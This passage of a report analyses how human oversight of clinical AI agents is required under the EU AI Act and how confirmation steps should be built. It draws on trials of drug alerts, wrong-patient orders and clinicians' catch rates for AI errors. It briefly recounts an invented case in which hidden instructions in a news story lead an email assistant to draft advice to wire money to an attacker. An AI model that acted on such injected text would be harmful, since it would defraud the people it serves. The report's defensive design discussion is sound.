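The assessment must describe how the deployer will use the system, how often and for how long. It must also cover which groups the system may affect, how it could harm them, how the deployer will implement human oversight and what the deployer will do if the harm occurs. For a triage tool, this could mean naming the nurse who can move a patient up the queue and giving patients a way to complain. The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if the facts change.

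The deployer can reuse earlier assessments in similar cases. Hospitals that process health data on a large scale usually have to carry out a data protection impact assessment anyway, and the Omnibus now lets them refer to that assessment or copy relevant parts of it.

Article 27 requires this assessment for an eligibility tool but not for a dosing agent that could cause a fatal bleed. The device rules already require the manufacturer to assess physical harm, but they cover unfair access to care, the main worry with eligibility software, in much less depth. Still, the agent could reduce doses too often in one group of patients, and Article 27 would not require the hospital to check for that in advance.

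### Whether a person must approve every action

Article 14 does not require a person to confirm an AI system's output before the system acts on it. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, but they may do so after the action has taken effect. Paragraph 5 supports this reading. Legislators expressly prohibited acting on a biometric identification until two people have confirmed the match, and they wrote no similar rule for medical treatment.

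An agent that acts within set limits (level A3) could therefore comply in principle, but the provider would still have to show that the other oversight measures matched the risk. That would be difficult for an anticoagulant, because restoring the old order doesn't undo a dose the patient has already taken.

Spain's AI supervisor prefers approval in advance. In its non-binding guideline on human oversight, last revised on 10 December 2025, AESIA (2025) describes validation of each action as the level it usually recommends for high-risk uses, even when the volume is high. It does not particularly recommend systems that act first and let a person reverse the action later, because the harm may be hard to undo. (AESIA calls this second arrangement "human on the loop", a label AMIA uses for supervision while the system runs.)

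The guideline's example is a smart insulin pump. The system proposes the next dose, and a doctor checks it against the patient's blood values and validates or adjusts it before the patient takes it. This would work for occasional doses, but it is a poor model for pumps that adjust insulin every few minutes, because no doctor could validate each change. AESIA itself accepts that approving every action is often impossible at high volumes. The advice is much easier to follow for the anticoagulant agent, which might propose four changes a week on a ward.

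AESIA also lets the deployer choose the autonomy level and expects the provider to supply the technical means for each level. This is consistent with the Act only if the provider designed and assessed the system for those levels. A hospital that switched off the confirmation step against the provider's instructions would breach Article 26, and might have changed the system enough to take on the provider's duties itself.

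Data protection law may limit delegation further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a system can meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still produce an automated decision under Article 22. They rely on a judgment by the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court looked at whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the agency's automated score, even though a person could have decided otherwise.

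On that reasoning, a decision might not count as human if a doctor approves almost every proposed dose without looking. The judgment concerned credit, though, and a court might treat medical care differently. The argument applies more directly to software that helps decide who receives publicly funded care, where an official applies or rejects a score much as a bank does.

### What counts as effective oversight

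Paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, but the Act doesn't say how effective. It doesn't set how many errors reviewers must catch, how often they may wrongly change a correct output, or how long a review must take. A single number for every high-risk system would make little sense, since missing one wrong dose in ten is far more serious than missing one badly ordered image in ten. But without one, a company and a regulator can look at the same results and disagree about whether the oversight works.

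*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. For the anticoagulant agent, a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that the manual discusses automation bias. An experiment could give doctors a mix of right and wrong dose proposals and count how many wrong ones they approve. The agent could easily pass the checklist even if doctors approved many of the wrong doses in the experiment.

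Notified bodies will have to make some of these judgements first, because their assessment of a medical device will include the AI Act's requirements. A checklist is less work for everyone involved, but it is weak evidence that people can "effectively" oversee the system, as Article 14 requires. The provider should have to test the doctor and the software together, at least for a system that can cause serious bleeding.

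### Awareness of automation bias

The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but does not require providers to remove the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they set out two ways to interpret the rule.

On the narrower reading, the provider only has to tell people about automation bias, which it could do in the manual and perhaps with a reminder when the doctor logs in. This reading is close to the literal wording, and it suits a law aimed at companies that cannot control how tired or busy a doctor is. The drafting history also gives it some support. Parliament had earlier called for safety by design, training and meaningful oversight to "overcome" automation bias, but Article 14 requires only awareness.

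Laux and Ruschemeier prefer a broader reading, under which providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. They argue that the requirement of effective oversight would be meaningless if nobody checked whether the warnings worked. They would also let proof that the bias occurred count as evidence that the provider had failed in its duty, which could lead to a substantial fine. VDE goes beyond the text of Article 14 and lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure.

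The narrower reading fits subparagraph (b) better, but the provider also has to satisfy paragraph 1. If the provider's own trial showed doctors approving most of the wrong doses, a reminder on the login screen would hardly make their oversight effective. A provider that never ran such a trial would be harder to fault, which gives providers a reason not to run one.

The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but many causes of automation bias lie with the hospital, including workload, task difficulty and the working environment. Yet Article 26, which sets out the hospital's duties, doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would read it together with Article 14, which mentions it, so that the hospital must also make staff aware of automation bias as far as it controls the causes. This is a plausible reading of "training" and "support" in Article 26, but a hospital's lawyer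 could reply that legislators left the bias out deliberately.

A stronger duty could also make doctors too suspicious. To protect itself, a company might attach a warning to every proposed dose, and doctors might then reject correct reductions. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. Legislators may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep people in control. In the anticoagulant case, that error would be rejecting a correct reduction, which would leave the patient on a dose her kidneys can't clear.

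Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, since the doctor may have considered the case properly and still made a mistake. The right answer may also be uncertain, because a patient staying on the higher dose without bleeding doesn't show that the dose was correct. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who review the working conditions and records, including how quickly people made their decisions. Such an expert could learn much more from fifty approvals made in two seconds each than from one bad outcome.

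### The draft European standard

A technical standard could settle some of these questions. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies may still comply another way.

On 7 August 2026, the German standards body DIN published the English draft of prEN 18229-3, the standard on human oversight in the series *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public could comment until 7 October. Older guidance, including VDE's and AESIA's, cites Part 1 of the series for human oversight, but DIN now lists Part 1 as covering only logging.

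DIN's published contents list for the draft names three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. For the anticoagulant agent, a pharmacist might read last month's dose changes, receive an alert whenever the agent proposes to halve a dose, or watch the proposals as they arrive. None of the category titles includes approval before an action, though a confirmation step might still fall under one of them or under the separate clauses on disregarding and overriding outputs. The list gives retrospective review a prominent place, whereas AESIA is reluctant to rely on it for high-risk systems.

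Other headings cover practical limits that Article 14 does not state. One is "Reaction timeframe", which matters because a doctor may have several hours to correct an anticoagulant order before the next dose, but only seconds to correct a fast infusion. The next clauses cover cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and "Overload and conflict". If the overload clause requires providers to plan for overseers who receive more alerts than they can handle, providers would have to consider workload when designing the product. The Act currently leaves workload mostly to hospitals, through their duty to support overseers.

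The draft also has clauses on the conditions for measures that deployers carry out and on "Limitations on residual risk". Depending on their final wording, these clauses could restrict how far a company can rely on the manual instead of fixing the product.

The draft has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another titled "Testing for automation bias". Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test, so this could be a significant addition. But both clauses fit on a single page, and the heading doesn't show whether the test will be compulsory or what result will count as a pass. Laux and Ruschemeier had proposed that the standards should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They thought that testing each oversight arrangement in an experiment might be the gold standard, but expected regulators to find this too expensive to require everywhere. As a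 cheaper alternative, they suggested a checklist verified by psychologists.

The draft standard is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page about the draft by the British standards body BSI. The draft is not specific to any sector. A hospital that only buys an agent is therefore not its main audience, nor is a device company looking for detailed advice about wards. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with both the AI Act and product laws such as the MDR at the same time.

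AESIA's guideline already recommends testing for automation bias with a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the hospital records how people respond. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to recognise the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider builds this mode, and the hospital uses it before launch and in training.

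AESIA restricts these seeded errors to test environments because one in live use could harm a patient. But doctors who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they do at the end of a night shift. The guideline also sets no pass mark, so each hospital would have to decide how many seeded errors a doctor can miss before losing permission to approve the agent's doses.

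## The confirmation step before a record is changed

A doctor's approval protects the patient only if she decides on current information and the record system then does exactly what she approved, so a confirmation gate needs safeguards both before and after she approves. Hospitals have little experience with such gates for AI agents, so most of the evidence on how to build one comes from computerised order entry, in which doctors type their own orders and software warns them about possible mistakes.

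### From the proposal to the written order

Suppose the anticoagulant agent has found that the 78-year-old woman's kidney function has fallen. A well-built gate would then work in six steps:

1. The agent submits a proposal that names the patient, the current order and the lower dose. It attaches the data it used, with their dates. The agent has no permission to change the record itself.
2. Software with fixed rules checks the proposal. Is the patient still on the ward and still taking this drug? Does the tablet come in that strength? Has anyone weighed her this month? A proposal that fails goes back to the agent or on to a person.
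3. The gate shows the doctor the old dose, the new dose, the kidney results and the weight, each with its date.
4. The doctor approves the order, changes it or rejects it. If she types a different dose, the rule checks run again, because she can make mistakes too.
5. The gate cancels the old order and enters the new one as a single operation, so the patient never has two anticoagulant orders or none.
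6. The gate reads the new order back from the record and compares it with the version the doctor approved. If they differ, it alerts her and the pharmacy.

The automatic checks work only if someone has written the rules in a form that software can apply. In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that AI oversight often lacks such rules. They give the example of an invented financial firm where an assistant drafts emails for a manager to review. After four months without trouble, the assistant reads a news story that contains hidden instructions and drafts advice to wire money to an attacker. The manager, who is busy and used to good drafts, sends it with minor edits. The firm had not written a rule that news stories may inform a summary but may never produce advice, and such a rule would have blocked the draft.

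A hospital could write a similar rule that text in a scanned referral letter can't trigger a drug order. Software can use rules to detect a two-year-old weight, but not a mislabelled blood sample or dehydration that nobody has recorded. The doctor has to catch the errors that software misses, and she has more time to do so if it has already dealt with the old weights.

Writing the change to the record and reading it back are easy to neglect because the doctor has already moved on to another patient. Suppose the record system accepts the new order but can't cancel the old one because a nurse has it open. The patient then has two anticoagulant orders, while the doctor believes she has lowered the dose. Or suppose the connection drops halfway and the gate retries, entering the new order twice. In both cases the doctor made no mistake, and she would learn of the problem only if the gate checked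 the result.

### Which actions should wait for approval

The usual reasons to hold an action for confirmation are that an error could cause serious harm or be hard to reverse. A wrong anticoagulant dose meets both criteria. A wrongly booked blood test leads to an unnecessary needle prick at worst, and the ward can cancel the test before blood is drawn.

A confirmation step always adds a wait, which is a reason to act without one when a change is urgent. If a patient's potassium is dangerously high and an agent proposes stopping a potassium drip, waiting twenty minutes for confirmation could do more harm than pausing the drip unnecessarily. The hospital might let the agent pause the drip at once and ask a doctor whether to restart it. That approach wouldn't be sensible for a new dose of a clotting drug, which can't be taken back once given.

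If nobody answers the proposed anticoagulant order, the old one stays in force and the patient receives the full dose that evening, even though nobody decided she should. Releasing the proposed order automatically would be worse, and under the Utah draft law that would be action without review. A better design gives each proposal a deadline and a second reviewer. If the ward doctor hasn't answered an hour before the evening drug round, the proposal goes to the doctor on call.

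### What doctors do with drug alerts

Drug alerts are the longest-running example of software that interrupts doctors as they place orders. They warn of an allergy, an interaction or an excessive dose, and the doctor can usually dismiss the warning and continue. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study.

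Pharmacists and physicians who checked those overrides against charts and guidelines judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. Clinicians often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For alerts about kidney function, the closest match to the anticoagulant case, reviewers judged 12% of overrides appropriate in one study and 87.5% in another, from intensive care. A hospital therefore can't tell from its override rate alone whether its doctors are ignoring good warnings or its software is producing bad ones.

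*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, from January 2026, still cites override rates above 90% and describes how repeated false alarms make overriding a habit. But the rate depends heavily on the alert and on who receives it. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%) warning that a patient's genes affect how they process certain painkillers. The rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology, where doctors frequently prescribe these painkillers.

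Clinicians sometimes override an alert because they want to postpone the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in kidney patients. Their most common reasons were that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. A confirmation step that offers only approval, change and rejection would force these clinicians to give a false answer. A ward doctor who wants to weigh the patient first needs a way to postpone the decision until a set time, when the proposal reappears.

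These numbers don't apply directly to the step where a doctor confirms an agent's proposed change. When she dismisses an alert, her own order goes ahead, but when she dismisses an agent's proposal, the record stays as it is. If most proposals are right and approving them is the quickest way to clear the queue, her habit of dismissing alerts could become a habit of approving proposals.

### A blocking alert that delayed treatment

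A hospital can respond to overrides by making an alert harder to dismiss. From August 2006, researchers at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tested this in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians. The alert warned against combining warfarin, an anticoagulant, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. Clinicians in one group got a nearly "hard stop" alert if they tried to prescribe the drugs together. The other group worked as usual.

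According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, about 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs produced 342 alerts. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which happened after 57.2% of the alerts in the hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had received their drugs late, two the antibiotic and two warfarin, though none came to harm.

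The trial shows that blocking changes what doctors order, but not that it prevented any bleeds, because it measured success by what was prescribed. The hard-stop group had 194 alerts, so about one patient was delayed for every fifty blocks. That rate is high if most of the blocked combinations would have been harmless under monitoring.

The same risk arises at an agent's confirmation step when the automatic checks reject a dose the doctor typed herself. She may have a good reason that no rule anticipated. If the software blocks her, someone such as an on-duty pharmacist needs to be able to lift the block within minutes, and the hospital should count how often these blocks make patients wait.

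### Making the doctor identify the patient

The best trial evidence on confirmation steps comes from the narrow problem of clinicians placing orders for the wrong patient. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) first counted these errors by searching records for orders that a clinician cancelled and soon afterwards placed for someone else. They checked 223 such events and found that 170 were wrong-patient orders. By this measure, clinicians in four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders.

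The researchers then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, sex and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. The third had no extra step. Compared with no extra step, the single click cut the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16%, and typing the details cut them by 40%.

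An ordinary approval button resembles the single click, the weaker of the two checks. Typing probably helped more because a clinician can't enter a patient's age without looking at it, or at least thinking about which patient she means. The result may not apply to dosing, because choosing an anticoagulant dose takes judgement, while a patient's initials have one right answer that is already on the screen. The measure also leaves out wrong orders that the clinician never noticed.

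*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a confirmation box that clinicians in five New York emergency departments couldn't close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell immediately by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. After two years the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the box was introduced, so most of the effect lasted even as clinicians got used to it. The study was a before-and-after comparison with control groups, which is weaker evidence than Adelman's randomised trial.

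Each check takes little time, but the total is large. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that typing the details added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. Green and colleagues' box stayed open for 4.2 seconds on average, but each wrong-patient order it prevented took 1.5 hours of physicians' time, or nearly 1,300 views of the box.

Later research favours showing the patient's photograph in the record, which adds no extra step. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the SAFER Guides, the US government's advice on safe use of health records, that strongly recommends doing so. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covered 2,558,746 orders, doctors made fewer wrong-patient errors when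 they could see a photograph. At a children's hospital system, *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event when the record had a photograph. Neither study assigned the photographs at random, so patients with a photograph may have differed from those without one.

The revision also dropped the advice, which experts had thought sensible, that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient's record at a time. A randomised trial and several other studies found no drop in wrong-patient errors with this limit, and staff worked around it by borrowing a colleague's log-in or giving orders verbally. If doctors worked around an AI agent's confirmation step in the same ways, the hospital would have a record of approvals by people who never saw the orders.

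Hospitals that want to use Adelman's measure on an agent will have to adapt it. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that the search excludes computer-generated orders and orders placed in batches. They also report that clinicians in a large health system placed 21.4 million orders in one year and withdrew 1.8% of them within 30 minutes. In more than 20,000 cases, the clinicians then reordered the same drug at a different dose. An agent's errors should be compared with how often clinicians correct their own orders, not with perfect ordering.

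### Batches, defaults and who may approve

Approving orders in batches saves clicks and suits similar, low-risk actions, such as repeat blood tests for twelve patients on the same drug. With dose changes, one bad order is easy to miss among eleven good ones, especially if a single "approve all" button covers all twelve.

The confirmation step should present actions that depend on each other as one decision. For example, lowering an anticoagulant dose means cancelling one order and entering another, and a doctor who approves only the second leaves both orders active. If the AI also proposes a follow-up blood test, the doctor should be able to refuse the test and still lower the dose.

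The default option matters when someone is tired or interrupted. If the screen opens with "approve" already selected, a stray press of the Enter key changes a patient's treatment. If it opens with "reject" selected, the same keystroke turns down a dose reduction the patient needs. Opening the screen with nothing selected requires one extra click and prevents both accidents. The agent's proposed dose is also a default, since the doctor starts from it and may never work out her own. Whether she should have to commit to a dose before seeing the agent's is a question of display design.

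Approving an order should require the same authority as writing it by hand. A hospital might let ward pharmacists approve dose reductions but leave the choice of drug to doctors. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?* describes an older precedent for approving orders prepared by someone else. For two months, nurses on a neonatal ward entered the medication orders and resident doctors countersigned them. The ward moved the software's warnings to the countersignature step so that the doctors saw them.

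The person who receives the proposal should know the patient as well as have the authority to approve it. The doctor covering three wards at night has the right to approve the dose change, but she has never met the patient. If the change can safely wait until morning, the confirmation step should hold it for the day team. The agent must also have its own account. If it acts through the doctor's log-in, the record will show that she entered the order, and nobody will be able to tell her decisions from the software's.

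### When new results arrive

An approval can go out of date before the next tablet is given. Suppose the doctor approves the lower dose at ten in the morning. The patient then receives fluids, and a blood test at three in the afternoon shows that her kidneys have recovered. The lower dose was right when the doctor approved it but is wrong by the evening round.

Just before writing the order, the gate can compare the data again and return the proposal if anything important has changed. The hospital has to define which changes are important. If every new temperature reading cancelled an approval, the doctor would have to approve the same order several times a day and would soon stop reading it. For the anticoagulant, the gate only needs to check the kidney result, the weight, the current dose, any sign of bleeding and any new drug that interacts with it.

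If the gate wrote the order at ten, the approval has already been carried out, and the agent needs to make a new proposal based on the new result. It should tell the doctor that this proposal would reverse a change she made that morning. Otherwise the proposal looks like an ordinary increase, and she may wonder whether the first one went through.

### How much time review takes

Reviewing the anticoagulant agent's proposals would take the ward only six minutes a week, at four proposals a week and 90 seconds each. The load grows when a hospital uses similar software for blood tests, repeat prescriptions, referrals and discharge paperwork.

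Take an invented ward with 30 patients where agents make five proposals per patient per day, or 150 in all.

| Average time per proposal | What a doctor can do in that time | Total per day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | Read the patient's name and the proposed action | 10 minutes |
| 30 seconds | Compare the proposal with the data on the screen | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 90 seconds | Open the chart and check a doubtful value | 3 hours 45 minutes |

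Few wards can spare a doctor for almost four hours, so without other changes the average time per proposal will drift towards the top row of the table. Sorting the proposals by risk helps. If 100 routine proposals take 10 seconds each, 40 others take 45 seconds each, and 10 dangerous ones take two minutes each, the total is about 67 minutes, and each dangerous proposal gets more time than in any row of the table.

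Daily totals also don't show peaks in workload. Laboratory results tend to arrive together in the morning. If they trigger 60 proposals at once and one doctor spends 90 seconds on each, she finishes the last one an hour and a half later. The system therefore has to let her review urgent proposals first.

The time it takes to catch one error depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the doctor notices:

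*review time per caught error = time per review ÷ (error rate × catch rate)*

If 4% of the agent's proposals are wrong and the doctor catches half of those, catching one error takes 75 minutes of review at 90 seconds per proposal. If a better version is wrong only 1% of the time and the doctor still catches half the errors, catching one takes five hours. That much time is justified to prevent a fatal bleed, but not a misbooked appointment. The case for reviewing low-risk actions one by one therefore weakens as an agent improves, even if doctors stay as alert as before.

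### When editing takes longer than writing

These estimates assume that the doctor mostly approves or rejects proposals. Changing a proposal takes longer, particularly when it is text. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied the editing of draft replies to patients' messages at a rural US health system. They used most of a set of 146,000 conversations to train models and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

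The researchers, most of them at Dartmouth College, estimated how much editing each AI draft would need by comparing it with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. They did not observe anyone editing. A second model checked the draft for the content of each sentence in the clinician's reply. The researchers then calculated how much of the clinician's reply the draft already contained and how much of the draft the clinician could keep. They combined the two shares into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the clinician would have nothing to change.

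The two best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing. Smaller models without special training or prompting averaged 0.10 on one set of messages and 0.16 on another. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24, about the same as the best models.

Competent clinicians answer the same message in different ways, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is bad. By this measure, the best models were about as useful as a colleague. These differences also mean that much of the editing would reflect taste. A hospital that counts edits to check whether clinicians still read the drafts would be counting both corrected errors and changes of wording.

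Some of the differences were clinical, however. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special training or prompting did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer could easily approve that draft, because it contains no obvious error and no sign that a question is missing.

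Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, guesses that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to edit less than 30% of it. By the study's estimate, even the best drafts need far more editing than that. Burdick also says that colleagues save about a quarter of their time on short messages, so the benefit may depend on length. The team has not yet measured how long editing takes, and it tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but the disagreement among clinicians will remain.

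The danger at a confirmation step is that a doctor who finds a draft mediocre can quickly send it as it is. An order form with a few fields is much easier to correct than three paragraphs of advice.

### ClinGuard

More automatic checking could reduce the number of poor proposals that reach the doctor. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a system from Duke University, published in October, that checks every action an agent proposes before it can change anything. A language model drafts the proposal but has no power to carry it out. A separate layer of software, working from fixed rules, asks in turn:

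- whether the agent may act for this patient and use these data;
- whether each claim points to a source in the record;
- whether hospital policy allows the action;
- whether the proposal is complete and consistent;
- how risky the action is, and who has to sign it.

The software then approves the proposal, sends it back for revision, vetoes it or passes it to a person. ClinGuard would stop a proposal that cited a dosing policy the hospital doesn't have. The ward doctor would still make the decision on the anticoagulant, because high-risk clinical orders stay drafts until an authorised clinician signs them.

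To catch stale data and altered orders, ClinGuard also computes a hash of the information the agent used and another of the action. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes whenever the underlying text does. If the patient's data have changed since the proposal, or the order differs from the authorised version, the hashes don't match and the action should not go through.

The researchers tested the checks on 300 proposals for moving patients to a skilled nursing facility, 200 for computer-generated patients and 100 from a database of real hospital records. They inserted five faults into copies of each proposal: a missing requirement, an invented policy, a skipped checkpoint, out-of-date patient data, and a half-finished action reported as complete. A fault counted as caught only if the right check responded to the faulty copy and not to the original. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the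 faults in the computer-generated cases and 87.4% in the real records.

Most of the misses in the computer-generated cases involved missing requirements, where the rate was 56.5%. The original cases already lacked a required document, so the check often flagged both the original and the altered version. ClinGuard caught the other four kinds of fault 99–100% of the time. The checks took about a tenth of a second of a roughly 25-second process, nearly all of which was spent waiting for the language model.

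These are good results for a test of whether the software follows its own rules. But no clinician took part, and the researchers derived the faults from those same rules. Real errors may not break any of them, since a proposal can cite a real policy, use current data and still be bad for the patient.

A bigger gap is that no proposal reached approval, partly because the records lacked forms and insurance details that the rules required. The test therefore can't show how often ClinGuard would let a good order through promptly, and delays to good orders ended the Philadelphia trial. Wu and colleagues do not claim a clinical benefit. They plan a trial at Duke in which hospital units will adopt the system in random order, first with the software only drafting actions and then with a person signing off on everything that leaves the unit.

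### Write access in today's record systems

Outside developers can't simply connect such a gate to a hospital's records. Wu and colleagues report that companies that make record systems broadly allow other software to read data through a common standard called FHIR. But they restrict write access, such as the ability to place an order or send a referral, and developers must negotiate for it. Some companies offer it only through their own app platforms, which have separate certification.

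Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* reported in September 2026 that clinicians could now use ChatGPT to summarise notes, laboratory results and medications from Epic's records. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains that the connection can read records but cannot update them, place orders or message patients. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account and sees only the charts they could already open. OpenAI tells hospitals to try the connection on made-up records before they use it with real ones.

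An anticoagulant assistant built on this connection would stay at level A1 and need no gate, because the doctor would enter the order herself. She could still mistype the dose or open the wrong patient's chart, which are the errors that order-entry checks are meant to prevent.

Epic requires clinicians to review the orders its own charting tool queues. That rule doesn't settle whether a doctor may sign the whole queue with one click, whether a queued order expires when a new result arrives, or whether anything checks the order after it enters the record. A hospital can find out in a test environment before using the tool with patients. For example, it could queue a dose reduction for a made-up patient, enter a normal kidney result, and see whether the system still lets the doctor sign.

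## How often clinicians catch the system's errors

In most simulations where caught errors can be counted, clinicians caught half or fewer of the wrong outputs researchers showed them. They also rejected many of the correct outputs or changed them for the worse. Whether a clinician's review makes treatment safer depends on both rates and on how often the system is wrong.

### Errors that pass and errors that review adds

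Call the catch rate *d* and the wrongful-change rate *f*, and let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone reviews them. Out of *N* outputs, *N·e* are wrong and *N·(1 − e)* are right. After review:

*errors that pass = N · e · (1 − d)*

*new errors that review adds = N · (1 − e) · f*

Suppose the anticoagulant agent proposes 1,000 doses across several hospitals and 4% of them are wrong. The doctors catch half of the 40 wrong doses and reject 2% of the 960 correct ones, so 20 wrong doses get through and the doctors turn down 19 correct ones. Patients end up with 39 errors, compared with 40 if no one had reviewed the proposals, and the review takes the doctors 25 hours at 90 seconds per proposal.

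The result changes a great deal with the agent's accuracy, even if the doctors work exactly as before.

| State of the agent | Wrong proposals in 1,000 | Wrong ones that pass | Right ones rejected | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved version, 1% wrong | 10 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Ordinary version, 4% wrong | 40 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| After an unnoticed change of laboratory units, 50% wrong | 500 | 250 | 10 | 260 |

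Review lowers the number of errors when *e·d* is larger than *(1 − e)·f*, which rearranges to:

*e > f ÷ (d + f)*

With these doctors, the break-even point is an error rate of 3.8%. Below that, they add more errors than they remove.

This count treats every error as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Let *k* be the harm from wrongly changing a right output, divided by the harm from letting a wrong one through. Review then lowers the total harm when:

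*e > k·f ÷ (d + k·f)*

If a wrong anticoagulant dose does ten times as much harm as a wrongly rejected correction, *k* is 0.1 and the break-even point falls to 0.4%, so even the improved agent is worth reviewing. For an agent that proposes stopping a potassium drip in an emergency, a wrongful refusal might be five times worse than an unnecessary pause. That would raise the break-even point to about 17%, and routine review would probably do more harm than good.

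The formulas leave out some things that matter on a ward. A rejected wrong proposal counts as a catch, but the patient may still not get the right treatment. If the agent proposes too large a dose reduction and the doctor only rejects it, the patient stays on the old dose, which is too high. Doctors may also catch the most dangerous errors and miss the trivial ones, or the reverse. And *d* and *f* can change for the same doctor, depending on the workload, the screen and how often the agent has been wrong lately.

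### Reviewing drafted replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one doctor corrected all four.

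Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelt the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Five of the 20 doctors caught that error.

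At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits. So for each draft, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits to check whether clinicians still read the drafts would count these doctors as attentive, even though they missed the error.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. The main measure was whether the doctors removed the errors, which gives a catch rate but doesn't show how often they wrongly changed the drafts.

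Clinicians seem more selective at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in a New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024, and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in real-world pilots and that clinicians almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it. Discarded drafts can't mislead patients, but clinicians presumably keep the drafts that look good, and the reply about stomach viruses probably looked good. Neither finding shows how many errors remained in the drafts that patients received.

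### Diagnosing with wrong advice

Doctors who have studied AI's weaknesses still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half the physicians saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

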